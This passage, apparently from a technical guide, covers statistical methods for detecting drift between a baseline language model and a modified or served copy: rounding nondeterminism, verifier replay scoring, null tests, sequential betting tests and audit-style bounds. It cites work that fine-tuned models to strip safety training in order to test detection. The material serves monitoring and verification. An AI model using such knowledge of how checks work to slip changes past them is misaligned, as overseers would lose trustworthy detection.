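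These differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes changing outputs to the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The graphics processor's routines (also called kernels, but unrelated to the similarity scores in Section 5) add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The paper argues against the common explanation that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating one matrix multiplication on the same processor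 gives exactly the same result every time.

In one experiment, the lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a version of Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With new routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test, they increased the time to process 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 42.

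Those routines don't guarantee the same result on another type of processor. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the top token's probability was generally less stable on four processors than on two, and that 32-bit precision removed most of the numerical error. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Kaplan ran one model with greedy decoding on a graphics card and on a laptop, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens.

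### Scoring near-ties by their margin

Rounding mostly changes which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied, so a test can allow for it by giving those changes little weight. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to verify that a provider served the model it advertised. A verifier who has the weights replays the provider's text with teacher forcing and checks each token.

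Many serving programs sample a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the highest total, $z_i+Tg_i$, where $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ the noise for token $i$. A number called the seed determines the noise. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, and any remaining disagreement comes from the logits. Let $\hat t$ be the token the verifier would have chosen and $t^*$ the provider's token. The score is

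$$\min\bigl\{(z_{\hat t}+Tg_{\hat t})-(z_{t^*}+Tg_{t^*}),\ \Delta_{\max}\bigr\}$$

The score is zero when the tokens match, and the cap $\Delta_{\max}$ keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the average. Suppose the verifier's two highest totals are 5.30 and 5.28. The score is 0.02 if the provider chose the second token and 2.00 if it chose a token with a total of 3.30. A plain count of mismatches would weight both cases equally. Unlike a margin cutoff, this method keeps every position in the average.

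At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so the verifier doesn't need the seed. The method detected 4-bit compression of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 using 300 tokens.

### The null test

Any drift statistic needs a threshold, and a null test sets it by putting the baseline in the modified model's place:

1. Fix the statistic, the sampling of prompts, the number of responses and the settings.
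2. Run the baseline twice, treat one run as the modified model, and compute the statistic.
3. Repeat this with fresh runs, under the conditions in which the real comparison will take place.
4. Set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the null results exceed.
5. Run the real comparison and check it against the threshold.

The null results also give a p-value, as in Section 5. If $k$ of $R$ null results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(R+1)$, where the added 1s count the real result itself. With 19 null results, the p-value therefore cannot fall below 0.05.

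The third step is the easiest to get wrong. If both baseline runs use identical batches on one idle machine, their outputs will be identical and the threshold will be zero. The first rounding difference in production will then set off an alarm.

A less extreme mismatch can be just as harmful. Suppose null runs on a quiet server give disagreement rates averaging 0.3% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so the threshold is about 0.38%. On a busy server, the same unchanged model averages 0.5% with the same spread and fails the check 99% of the time. Setting the threshold on the busy server and testing on the quiet one would instead hide drift. The threshold would be about 0.58%, and a modification that raised the average rate on the quiet server from 0.3% to 0.5% would exceed it only 5% of the time.

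Karvonen and colleagues measured how much the server matters for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The verifier ran on Nvidia H200 processors, with the same seed as the provider:

| How the provider ran the model | Tokens that matched | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, same H200 setup | about 100% | 0.00 |
| Unchanged, on A100 processors | 97% | 0.02 |
| Unchanged, Hugging Face serving software | 95% | 0.06 |
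| 8-bit attention cache, H200 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights, H200 | 93% | 0.05 |

A threshold set from the matched H200 runs would make the unchanged Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100s look as if it had a compressed cache. On Hugging Face's software, the unchanged model had a higher mean score than the 4-bit copy. Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, didn't have this problem, because about 99% of their tokens matched on every setup that ran them unmodified. Qwen3-30B-A3B may have varied more because it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and small numerical differences can change which ones.

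Pooling honest runs from several types of hardware prevents these false alarms but makes the test less sensitive. With A100 and H200 runs pooled, the mean score could not reliably detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B even from 10,000 tokens, whereas a few thousand were enough on matched hardware.

It is better to run both models on the same machines at the same time, alternating their requests so that load affects both equally. If the provider is about to retire the baseline, the evaluator should collect null results beforehand at different hours and on different days. If the modification is itself a move to new hardware, the hardware's effect is part of the drift, so it doesn't belong in the null distribution.

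### Two baseline answers to each prompt

Kaplan built null tests into a comparison of answer quality. (This is a different study from the similarly titled one on disposition drift in Section 2.) The baseline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered each of 220 prompts twice at temperature 0.7, and six modified setups each answered every prompt once. Claude Sonnet 5 rated every answer from 1 to 7 without being told which version wrote it. A version's score on a prompt was its rating minus the average of the baseline's two ratings.

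The second baseline answer matters because a single answer may be unusually bad, which would make every modified version look good on that prompt. In a pilot, the correlation between different versions' scores was 0.49 with one baseline answer per prompt and 0.12 with two.

A calculation explains most of this fall. Let $v$ be the variance of ratings between repeated answers to a prompt. A score against one baseline answer has variance $2v$, of which $v$ comes from the shared baseline, so the correlation is 0.5. A score against the average of two baseline answers has variance $1.5v$, of which $0.5v$ is shared, so the correlation is 0.33. The most damaged versions had much more variable scores, so the shared part is a smaller fraction of the total variance. With the spreads that Kaplan reports, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.15.

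The two baseline answers also provide a null test. Both come from the same distribution, so the expected difference between their average ratings is zero even if the judge is biased. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8% of the variance in a version's score, so a more consistent judge would hardly have narrowed the intervals.

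A second null test checked the software. In strict speculative decoding, the full model accepts or replaces a draft model's tokens by a rule that preserves the full model's output distribution, apart from rounding. Any loss of quality therefore points to a bug in the code. The test exposed two bugs during development, and in the final run the difference was 0.05 points (−0.06 to 0.16). On Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01), and Kaplan could not establish why. An evaluator checking a fine-tuned model can run a similar test by loading the baseline's weights into the software that will run the modified model.

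Without a null test, ordinary variation is easy to mistake for damage. On 5 of 40 hard problems, the 4-bit copy's result (right or wrong) differed from that of the baseline's first answer. The baseline's own second answer differed on 9, so the 4-bit copy's 5 differences alone don't indicate damage. The 3-bit copy differed on 13, which is not clearly worse than 9 in a sample this small, although its ratings were clearly lower.

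### More conclusive results can mean more errors

A null test controls false alarms but doesn't show whether the interval around a real difference is reliable. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, tested this with simulated updates whose true effects they knew. Their models were simple logistic-regression classifiers, not language models. In each audit, they compared an updated classifier with its original on the same cases to determine whether the gap between two groups' true-positive rates (the share of real positives that the classifier finds) had grown, shrunk or stayed within a margin of 0.5 percentage points.

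Both intervals come from the same bootstrap resamples, which are random redraws of the audit data. The percentile interval contains the middle 95% of the resampled estimates, and the basic interval is its mirror image around the original estimate. If the estimate is −1.9 points and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to 0.4, the basic interval runs from −4.2 to −0.6. Both are 3.6 points wide, but only the basic interval lies entirely below −0.5, the threshold for concluding that the gap shrank.

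In one setting with 2,000 audits, the results were:

| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Wrong, as a share of all conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 10.3% |

About five times as many audits reached a conclusion with the basic interval, but those conclusions were nearly three times as likely to be wrong. Of the 43 errors, 13 were findings of a reduction that had not happened. Across 64 other simulated setups, the basic interval contained the true change less often than the other method did in 41 and more often in 19. An evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results and test it on simulated data where the true change is known.

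An absolute gap can't be negative, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel. If two groups both have a true rate of 50%, samples of 500 and 2,000 cases show an average gap of 2.0 percentage points instead of zero. Total variation estimated from sampled text has the same upward bias. Subtracting the average gap expected when there is no real difference doesn't correct this, because the bias shrinks as the real difference grows. In Ceross and Zhu's example, the bias is only 0.04 points when the true gap is 5 points, so subtracting 2.0 would give an average estimate of about 3 points.

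### Testing every hour

A test with a 5% significance threshold has about a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs on an unchanged model. Running it hourly, or 8,760 times a year, produces about 438 false alarms.

Dividing the 5% among all 8,760 hourly tests keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year at or below 5%. But each test then needs a p-value below 0.0000057, and getting one that small from baseline comparisons takes more than 175,000 of them. This method also doesn't combine evidence across hours, so it can miss a slight drift that appears in every hour's results but is never strong enough in a single hour to trigger an alarm.

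A sequential test instead accumulates evidence as prompts are run, and the evaluator can check it after every prompt. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a sequential method called testing by betting. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models behave differently. If they behave the same, the bets are fair and the bettor does not profit on average.

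For each prompt, both models respond, and a scoring function rates each response between 0 and 1, for toxicity, say. Call the baseline's rating $b_t$ and the modified model's $b'_t$. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier ratings, turns each rating into a number that must stay within a fixed limit below 0.5. The betting score and the wealth are

$$S_t=\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}},\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}\times S_t$$

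Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With $\varepsilon=0$ and identical models, $\phi(b_t)$ and $\phi(b'_t)$ have the same average, so the average betting score is 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$:

$$P\Bigl(\sup_t W_t\ge \tfrac1\alpha\Bigr)\le\alpha$$

For $\alpha=0.05$, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 20. A bettor who stops on reaching 20 still has an average wealth of at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This 5% limit covers the whole monitoring period, however often the evaluator looks.

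### A worked run

Suppose $\phi$ is 0.2 for an acceptable response and −0.2 for a toxic one. With no tolerance, a prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.4 if only the modified model's response is toxic, and by 0.6 if only the baseline's is. All other prompts leave the wealth unchanged. The last column shows the same run with a tolerance of 0.02, which divides the wealth by $e^{0.02}$ at every prompt.

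| Prompts so far | Only modified toxic | Only baseline toxic | Wealth, ε = 0 | Wealth, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 12 | 4 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 16 | 4 | 28.2 | 5.7 |

With no tolerance, the test reports a change by the 80th prompt. With a tolerance of 0.02 and the same rates, the wealth would take about 138 prompts to reach 20.

The tolerance is a threshold for the largest average difference, $\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)$, that any permitted network could find. In this example, that difference is 0.4 × (20% − 5%) = 0.06. A model within the tolerance sets off an alarm at most 5% of the time, but the test may miss drift just above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the wealth in this example would shrink over time, even though the true distance is 0.06. Richter and colleagues' proof that the test eventually detects drift requires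 the network's bets to grow the wealth fast enough.

### How well the sequential test works

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the checkpoints closest to the baseline. More distant checkpoints needed fewer prompts. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm in the 24 tests they ran per model. Because they ran so few tests, the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the experiment is.

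Choosing the tolerance is harder. In one experiment, the researchers set it to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3's toxicity ratings under two sets of sampling settings. This gives the number a practical meaning, but the estimate depends on the network and the amount of data. For two of the fine-tuned checkpoints, the estimated distance kept rising until the researchers had used the entire data set. In another experiment, one model that should have passed failed 3 of 24 tests at two tolerance settings. If the false-alarm rate were actually 5%, three or more tests would fail about 12% of the time, so the failures could be due to chance or to an error in the estimated distance.

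Long monitoring can also delay detection. If only the first model is toxic on 5% of prompts and only the second is toxic on another 5%, the fixed bets in the worked run reduce the wealth to about 0.00016 after 1,000 prompts. A change that begins then would take about 280 prompts to detect, instead of 72 if it had been present from the start. A trained network should learn to bet less when it finds no difference, which would shorten the delay. The evaluator can also start a new test every month, but the tests must share the 5% false-alarm rate, so twelve monthly tests would each use a threshold of 240 instead of 20.

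### How the prompts must arrive

The proof assumes that the pairs of ratings are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the evaluator should draw prompts at random from the population and send them in random order. If the models are identical and the tolerance is zero, the order does not matter, because both models answer the same prompt and every bet is fair whatever the prompt's topic.

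When the tolerance is above zero, the order of the prompts can change the test's result. Suppose that 5% of traffic is medical, that on 75% of medical prompts the modified model is toxic and the original is not, and that the models otherwise behave identically. With the bets above, the overall distance is 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.015, which is within a tolerance of 0.02. But if medical prompts arrive together, about 13 in a row are enough to raise the wealth from 1 to 20, and the test would then reject a model that is acceptable on average.

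Live traffic often arrives in such clusters, partly because different countries are active at different hours. Drawing each prompt at random from a stored month of requests avoids the clustering. The two models also need to run on matched servers under matched load. Otherwise, the bettor can profit from differences caused by a busy machine rather than by the models.

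## Using audit methods to bound how much drift a sample could have missed

The sequential test in Section 7 assumes that drift is within the tolerance until the evidence shows otherwise, so a small sample favors the modified model. Auditors start from the opposite assumption. An election auditor assumes that the announced winner lost, and confirms the result only if a random sample of ballots makes this very unlikely. *RiLACS* (2021), a paper on election audits, calls this testing the complement of the claim. A drift check done this way assumes that the disagreement rate is at or above the tolerance, and the model passes only if the sample makes that very unlikely. The 20 matching positions in Section 1's example would therefore not be enough for a model to pass at a tolerance of 5%.

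### Samples with no disagreements

If the true disagreement rate is $d$, the chance that $n$ independent random draws all agree is $(1-d)^n$. For a rate of 1% and 299 draws, this is $0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495$. An evaluator who finds no disagreement in 299 draws can therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For any sample size and error probability $\alpha$, solving $(1-d)^n=\alpha$ gives the upper bound

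$$d_U=1-\alpha^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

Since $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3, the 95% bound is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of 2% requires about 150 draws without a disagreement, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

The 95% means that if the evaluator uses the procedure on many models whose rates are at or above the tolerance, at most 5% of them will pass. A model that passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being within the tolerance, because that chance also depends on how many of the submitted models are bad.

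The bound also solves a problem from Section 4. A sample of 880 confident positions could easily contain no disagreements, which would make the estimated standard error zero. In that case, the exact upper bound on the disagreement rate among confident positions is still 0.34%. Since these make up 85% of all positions, they could add up to 0.29 percentage points to the overall rate.

### Samples with a few disagreements

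If the sample contains $x$ disagreements, the upper bound is the rate at which a result this low or lower would have probability $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom nk d_U^{\,k}(1-d_U)^{n-k}=\alpha$$

For 3 disagreements in 1,000 draws, the observed rate is 0.3% and the 95% upper bound is about 0.77%. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate gives only 0.58%, which is too low because the normal approximation is inaccurate for such small counts.

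When the evaluator draws without replacement from a finite list, the hypergeometric distribution replaces the binomial. If $K$ of the $N$ prompts on the list have changed, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none of them is

$$\binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom Nn$$

Ruling out three or more changed prompts in a suite of 300 takes 189 comparisons that all show no change, and ruling out even one takes 285. For three or more, the binomial formula would require 299 comparisons, almost the whole suite. For a month of traffic, the two formulas give practically the same answer.

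A cleverer search cannot reduce these numbers much. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) studied filters that select documents for human review. They proved that ruling out $m$ missed relevant documents among the $N_0$ that the filter did not select takes on the order of $N_0/m$ checks, even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose each check. They also proved that checking only the selected documents cannot bound how many relevant ones the filter missed. Similarly, comparing models only at uncertain positions cannot bound the drift at confident ones.

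### How clustering weakens the bounds

All these bounds assume independent draws, but 300 positions from three responses are not independent. With 20 positions per response and a correlation of 0.05 between positions in the same response, the design effect is 1.95, so a 1% bound requires roughly 583 positions instead of 299. This correction is only approximate, and the correlation cannot be estimated from a sample with no disagreements. In the worst case, a modification changes every position in 1% of responses and nothing elsewhere. The evaluator then needs 299 responses, regardless of how many positions each one contains.

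A safer method is to treat the whole response as one draw and count it as a failure if any position disagrees. That works when disagreements are rare, but at the 1.9% rate of the compressed Qwen3-8B copy, nearly every long response would fail. The evaluator can instead record the share of positions that disagree in each response, which always lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound on the average share, with each response counting equally:

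$$\text{observed average}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 responses and an observed average of 1%, the 95% bound is 4.9%. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, used a similar bound to check whether models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on new wordings. They note that the bound holds for any sample size but can be too wide to be useful. With 200 questions, the margin of error is 19 percentage points in either direction, so they also report the usual large-sample interval.

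### Tolerable and expected rates

Auditors use attribute sampling to estimate how often a company breaks one of its own rules, such as requiring a manager to approve every payment. ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, uses two rates. In the New Zealand version, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), the tolerable rate is the highest rate of violations (called deviations) that the auditor will accept. The expected rate is the auditor's forecast of the deviation rate, based on knowledge of the company or a small preliminary sample. According to the British and Irish version, FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), a lower tolerable rate or a higher expected rate calls for a larger sample, but once a population is large, its size makes almost no difference.

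The expected rate matters because a sample can be large enough to reject bad models but too small to pass good ones. The table assumes a tolerance of 2% and 95% confidence:

| Disagreements allowed | Independent draws needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 32% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% | 46% |
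| 6 | 590 | 97% | 62% |

Allowing no deviations, as in the first row, is called discovery sampling. It suits events that should almost never happen, such as a modified model answering a dangerous request that the baseline refused. It needs the fewest draws, but here it would fail more than half of the models with a true rate of 0.5%, which is well within the tolerance. Giving a model with a true rate of 1.9% an even chance of passing would take more than 50,000 independent draws, under a plan that allows some deviations.

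The current US standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low, but if the auditor finds two or more, the risk may be too high. This is consistent with the binomial formula. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of containing no deviations and a 42% chance of containing two or fewer. The example doesn't cover finding exactly one deviation, but the chance of one or fewer is 19%, which is too high for 95% confidence.

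An evaluator could also adopt audit rules for handling untestable items and apparent anomalies. Under ISA 530, an auditor who cannot test a sampled item, for example because the document is lost, must count it as a deviation. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 prompts produce a disagreement and another 10 time out on the modified model. Counting the timeouts as disagreements raises the upper bound from 0.77% to about 2.1%. Leaving them out could hide drift if the modification caused the timeouts. Auditors may treat a deviation as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made them highly certain that it does not represent the population. An evaluator should have similar evidence before dismissing an odd disagreement as a fluke.

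### Monetary-unit sampling

Large invoices matter more than small ones, so an auditor can draw individual dollars at random from the accounts and check the invoices that contain them. A $10,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample as a $100 invoice.

In a drift check, the counterpart of an invoice's value is how often people use a prompt, or how much harm a wrong answer could do. A random draw from a log of requests already favors common prompts. If the evaluator has a list of distinct prompts with usage counts, drawing them in proportion to those counts has the same effect. Let $\pi_i$ be prompt $i$'s share of the total weight and $f_i$ its drift, between 0 and 1. The quantity to bound is

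$$m^*=\sum_i\pi_i f_i$$

If the evaluator draws prompts with replacement in proportion to $\pi_i$, the Horvitz–Thompson weights cancel and the plain average of the sampled $f_i$ estimates $m^*$. The zero-finding bound then applies to the share of weight with drift rather than the share of prompts, so finding no drift in 299 draws limits $m^*$ to 1%.

Suppose a list has 9,900 ordinary prompts with a harm weight of 1 and 100 questions about drug doses with a weight of 50. The modified model gives wrong answers to 20 of the dose questions and is otherwise unchanged. Those 20 are 0.2% of the prompts but carry 6.7% of the weight. A simple random sample of 299 prompts would miss all of them 55% of the time, while a weighted sample of the same size would miss them about one time in a billion. The result depends on the harm weights, which are a matter of judgment, so the evaluator should set them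 before seeing any output from the modified model.

The PCAOB suggests that auditors individually examine any item whose error alone could reach the tolerable amount, and sample from the rest. By the same rule, with a 2% tolerance, a prompt template that accounts for 5% of a service's requests needs its own check.

### Risk-limiting election audits

The sample sizes above are fixed in advance. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) instead describes election audits that continue until there is strong enough evidence that the reported outcome is right, or until officials have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

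One of their examples has a risk limit of 10% and a candidate who reportedly won 60% of the vote. The auditor starts a running total at 1 and draws ballots at random. Each vote for the reported winner multiplies the total by 1.18, and each vote for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. The audit confirms the result if the total exceeds 9.9, which takes 14 ballots if all are for the winner ($1.18^{14}=10.15$). If the total falls below 0.011, officials count all the ballots. On average, the audit needs about 120 ballots when the winner's true share is 60% and 3,860 when it is 52%.

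The same method works for a disagreement rate. Suppose that the tolerance is 2%, the expected rate is 0.5% and the risk limit is 5%. The evaluator compares one random position from each randomly drawn response and multiplies a running total $T$ by

$$\frac{1-0.005}{1-0.02}=1.0153\ \text{ for an agreement},\qquad \frac{0.005}{0.02}=0.25\ \text{ for a disagreement}$$

The model passes when $T$ reaches 20. This total grows like the bettor's wealth in Section 7, but the bet is now against the claim that drift is too large, so a high total favors the model. In the run below, the only disagreement comes between the 100th and 150th draws:

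| Draws so far | Disagreements | $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 150 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 250 | 1 | 11.0 |
| 290 | 1 | 20.2 |

The model passes at draw 290. With no disagreements, it would have passed at draw 198. A fixed sample that allowed one disagreement would have needed 236 draws, so being able to check the result after every draw required 54 more draws in this run. A model with a true rate of 0.5% passes after about 370 draws on average. If the evaluator's guess of 0.5% is wrong, the audit may take longer, but a model with a rate of 2% or more still passes at most 5% of the time.

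$T$ tends to shrink for a model with a true rate of 1.9%, even though that rate is within the tolerance. On a declared test suite, the evaluator can then compare every position and learn the exact rate. According to *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021), auditors may switch to a full count at any time, because this never increases the risk of confirming a wrong result. Live traffic cannot be counted in full, so the evaluator has to set a maximum number of draws and reject any model that has not passed by then.

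The same paper describes how to audit an outcome that depends on several claims. The auditor tests the claims in parallel and confirms the outcome only after every one has passed. An evaluator could use this method to show that drift is within tolerance in each of five languages. Each language can be tested at the full 5% risk limit, because approval requires every language to pass. The search through 50 topics in Section 2 did need a correction for multiple tests, because a false alarm on any topic would have counted as a finding.

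Some election audits are even closer to a drift check because they compare the machine's record of each sampled ballot with a human reading. *Doing More With Less* (2025) bases the whole audit on the share of records that do not match. Suppose 10,000 people voted and the winner led by 4,000 votes to 3,500. Switching 250 votes would produce a tie, so the outcome is correct if fewer than 2.5% of the records are wrong. In a drift check, someone has to choose this tolerance because there is no margin of victory to set it.

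The choice of sample also has to be hard to manipulate. In a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, four people each supplied two digits of the seed for the random selection. The auditors then checked 198 of the 7,120 ballots, and all 198 matched the record. In a drift check, the provider should finalize the modified model before anyone draws the prompts, so that nobody can adjust the model to the sample.

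### Extending the method to financial audits

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines sequential audits with monetary-unit sampling. Its method estimates the misstated share of a company's money, whereas an election audit tests a reported result. This share is $m^*$ with invoices in place of prompts. The auditor draws transactions in proportion to their value, never draws the same one twice, and stops when the interval for $m^*$ is narrow enough. The interval remains valid however often the auditor checks it.

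Part of this interval can be computed without probability. The true total error is at least the error already found, and at most that error plus the whole value of the unchecked items. If an evaluator has checked prompts carrying 70% of the weight and their drift contributes 0.4 percentage points, then $m^*$ lies between 0.4% and 30.4%. Narrowing this range to 5 percentage points would mean checking 95% of the weight, but random sampling usually gives a probabilistic interval of that width much sooner.

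The researchers tested the method on simulated accounts with a few large transactions and many small ones, or the reverse. They aimed for an interval 5 points wide at 95% confidence. The audit had to check every transaction when it drew them with equal probability and ignored the bounds known with certainty, but drawing by value let it stop earlier. The researchers also simulated predictions of each transaction's error by randomly altering the true values. Accurate predictions further reduced the number of checks, and the method gave little weight to inaccurate ones. A compressed copy of the baseline could provide similar predictions in a drift check, as in Section 4.

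### The list of prompts is never complete

Audit guarantees depend on a complete list of items. Lindeman and Stark require a manifest that records how many ballots each box contains, and warn that an error in the manifest can make the risk limit wrong. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones.

A provider's log may contain every prompt from last month, but it does not contain next month's. An upper bound of 1% on last month's requests applies to next month only if people keep asking similar things, and a larger sample cannot test that assumption. A declared suite is a complete list of prompts, but a bound based on it covers only the prompts in the suite.

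### Why a sample cannot bound mean KL

Auditors can also put an upper bound on the error in any single item. Shekhar and colleagues assume that a company cannot lose more on a sale than the sale's recorded value. In an election, one misread ballot can change the gap between two candidates by at most two votes. At one token position, disagreement and total variation cannot exceed 1, but KL divergence has no upper bound.

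Suppose that 1 in 10,000 positions in the population has a KL of $v$ and the rest have a KL of zero. A sample of 1,000 positions misses all the nonzero ones about 90% of the time. These positions add $v/10{,}000$ to mean KL, which is 0.001 if $v$ is 10 and 0.01 if $v$ is 100. If serving software cuts off unlikely tokens that the baseline sometimes uses at these positions, $v$ is infinite and so is mean KL. A sample that misses them shows zero KL whatever the value of $v$, so it cannot provide an upper bound on mean KL. The same positions can add at most 0.0001 to mean total variation, because total variation at any position is at most 1.

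A standard error is calculated only from the values in the sample, so it does not bound the drift that the sample missed. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a similar difficulty in financial and election audits. Most errors are zero or small but a few can be large, which can make the usual approximations very inaccurate.

One remedy is to cap the measure. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) cap each token's prediction loss at 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) before computing bounds. With the same cap on KL, 299 draws with a KL of zero would limit the capped mean to 0.2 nats. This bound is still loose, since Felicio's 4-bit copies had a median KL of 0.108. For some smaller models, Eamaz and Soltanalian instead mix each predicted distribution with a small uniform one, so no token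 has zero probability. With their weight of 1/16 on the uniform part, KL could not exceed about 14.5 for Llama 3's vocabulary. Both methods give valid bounds, but on altered measures that understate the most extreme changes. An evaluator who needs a guarantee for the original models should bound disagreement or total variation.

### Certificates for quantized models

A sample gives a tighter bound if a proof has already ruled out drift in part of the population. Eamaz and Soltanalian's certificates, published in September 2026, do this for small edits to a quantized model's output head, the final layer that turns internal features into logits. For each input, a certificate shows how far the permitted edits together could move the top token's logit and each competitor's. If these movements cannot close the gap between the top token and any competitor, no combination of permitted edits can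 change the top token.

Researchers gave GPT-2 a separate output head with one-bit weights and tested it on 23,735 text passages. A proof showed that the signs of 50,623 weights could flip in any combination without changing any top prediction. In 16,384 trials, each flipping 5,063 of these signs, no prediction changed. When the researchers instead flipped the same number of weights, chosen by how strongly the inputs activated them, at least one prediction changed in every trial.

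The proof also makes sampling more efficient. In another experiment on GPT-2, each case paired a passage with a random edit to one weight. Depending on the setup, the proof covered between 82.0% and 96.5% of the cases. The researchers sampled only from the remaining cases and multiplied the result by their share of the total. If the proof covers a share $s$ and the overall rate of changed predictions is $D$, this reduces the variance by a factor of

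$$\frac{1-D}{1-s-D}$$

For $s=90\%$ and $D=0.5\%$, the factor is 10.5. In the experiment, with 4,096 sampled cases, the squared error was 5 to 29 times smaller than with ordinary sampling, but the 95% upper bounds improved only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. Unlike the confident positions in Section 4, the skipped cases are safe to leave out because a proof shows that their predictions cannot change.

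For larger models, Eamaz and Soltanalian tested their chosen sets of editable weights on 8,192 fresh passages. They counted a passage as one failure if any permitted edit could change any of the required predictions, which avoids treating neighboring tokens as independent. SmolLM2-1.7B with an 8-bit attention cache had no failures, which put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.121%. The rule of three would give 0.037%, but they computed 168 bounds that all had to hold together, so each one needed a much stricter confidence level.

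These bounds cover edits to a model that is already quantized, not its drift from the full-precision original. On OLMoE-1B-7B with an 8-bit and 4-bit attention cache, the upper bound for the edits was 0.260%, but compressing the cache had already changed 5.4% of the model's top predictions. The proof works because the edits affect only the last layer and leave the features entering it unchanged. Compressing or fine-tuning earlier layers changes those features, so the proof no longer applies.

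## What detecting drift, or failing to detect it, establishes

A drift check may show that two models' outputs differ on the tested prompts, that the models differ in ordinary use, or that the difference matters. Each claim requires a different kind of sample.

Any prompts can support the claim that the model differs from the baseline, as long as a null test shows that the baseline differs less from itself. Gao and colleagues used Wikipedia prompts to detect extra training on code, but those prompts did not measure how much the model's coding had changed. A claim about ordinary use requires a random sample from a defined population of requests. To show that the difference matters, the evaluator also needs to measure an outcome people care about, such as wrong drug doses, and set a limit on how much it may change.

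Finding no drift on hand-picked prompts is evidence about those prompts only, while finding none in a random sample can put an upper bound on drift in the whole population it was drawn from, as in Section 8.

### Why a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality

Suppose a baseline refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the modified model refuses 84 of another 100. The p-value is about 0.2, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 3, and a fall of 15 points would be a serious loss of safety. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never evidence for it.

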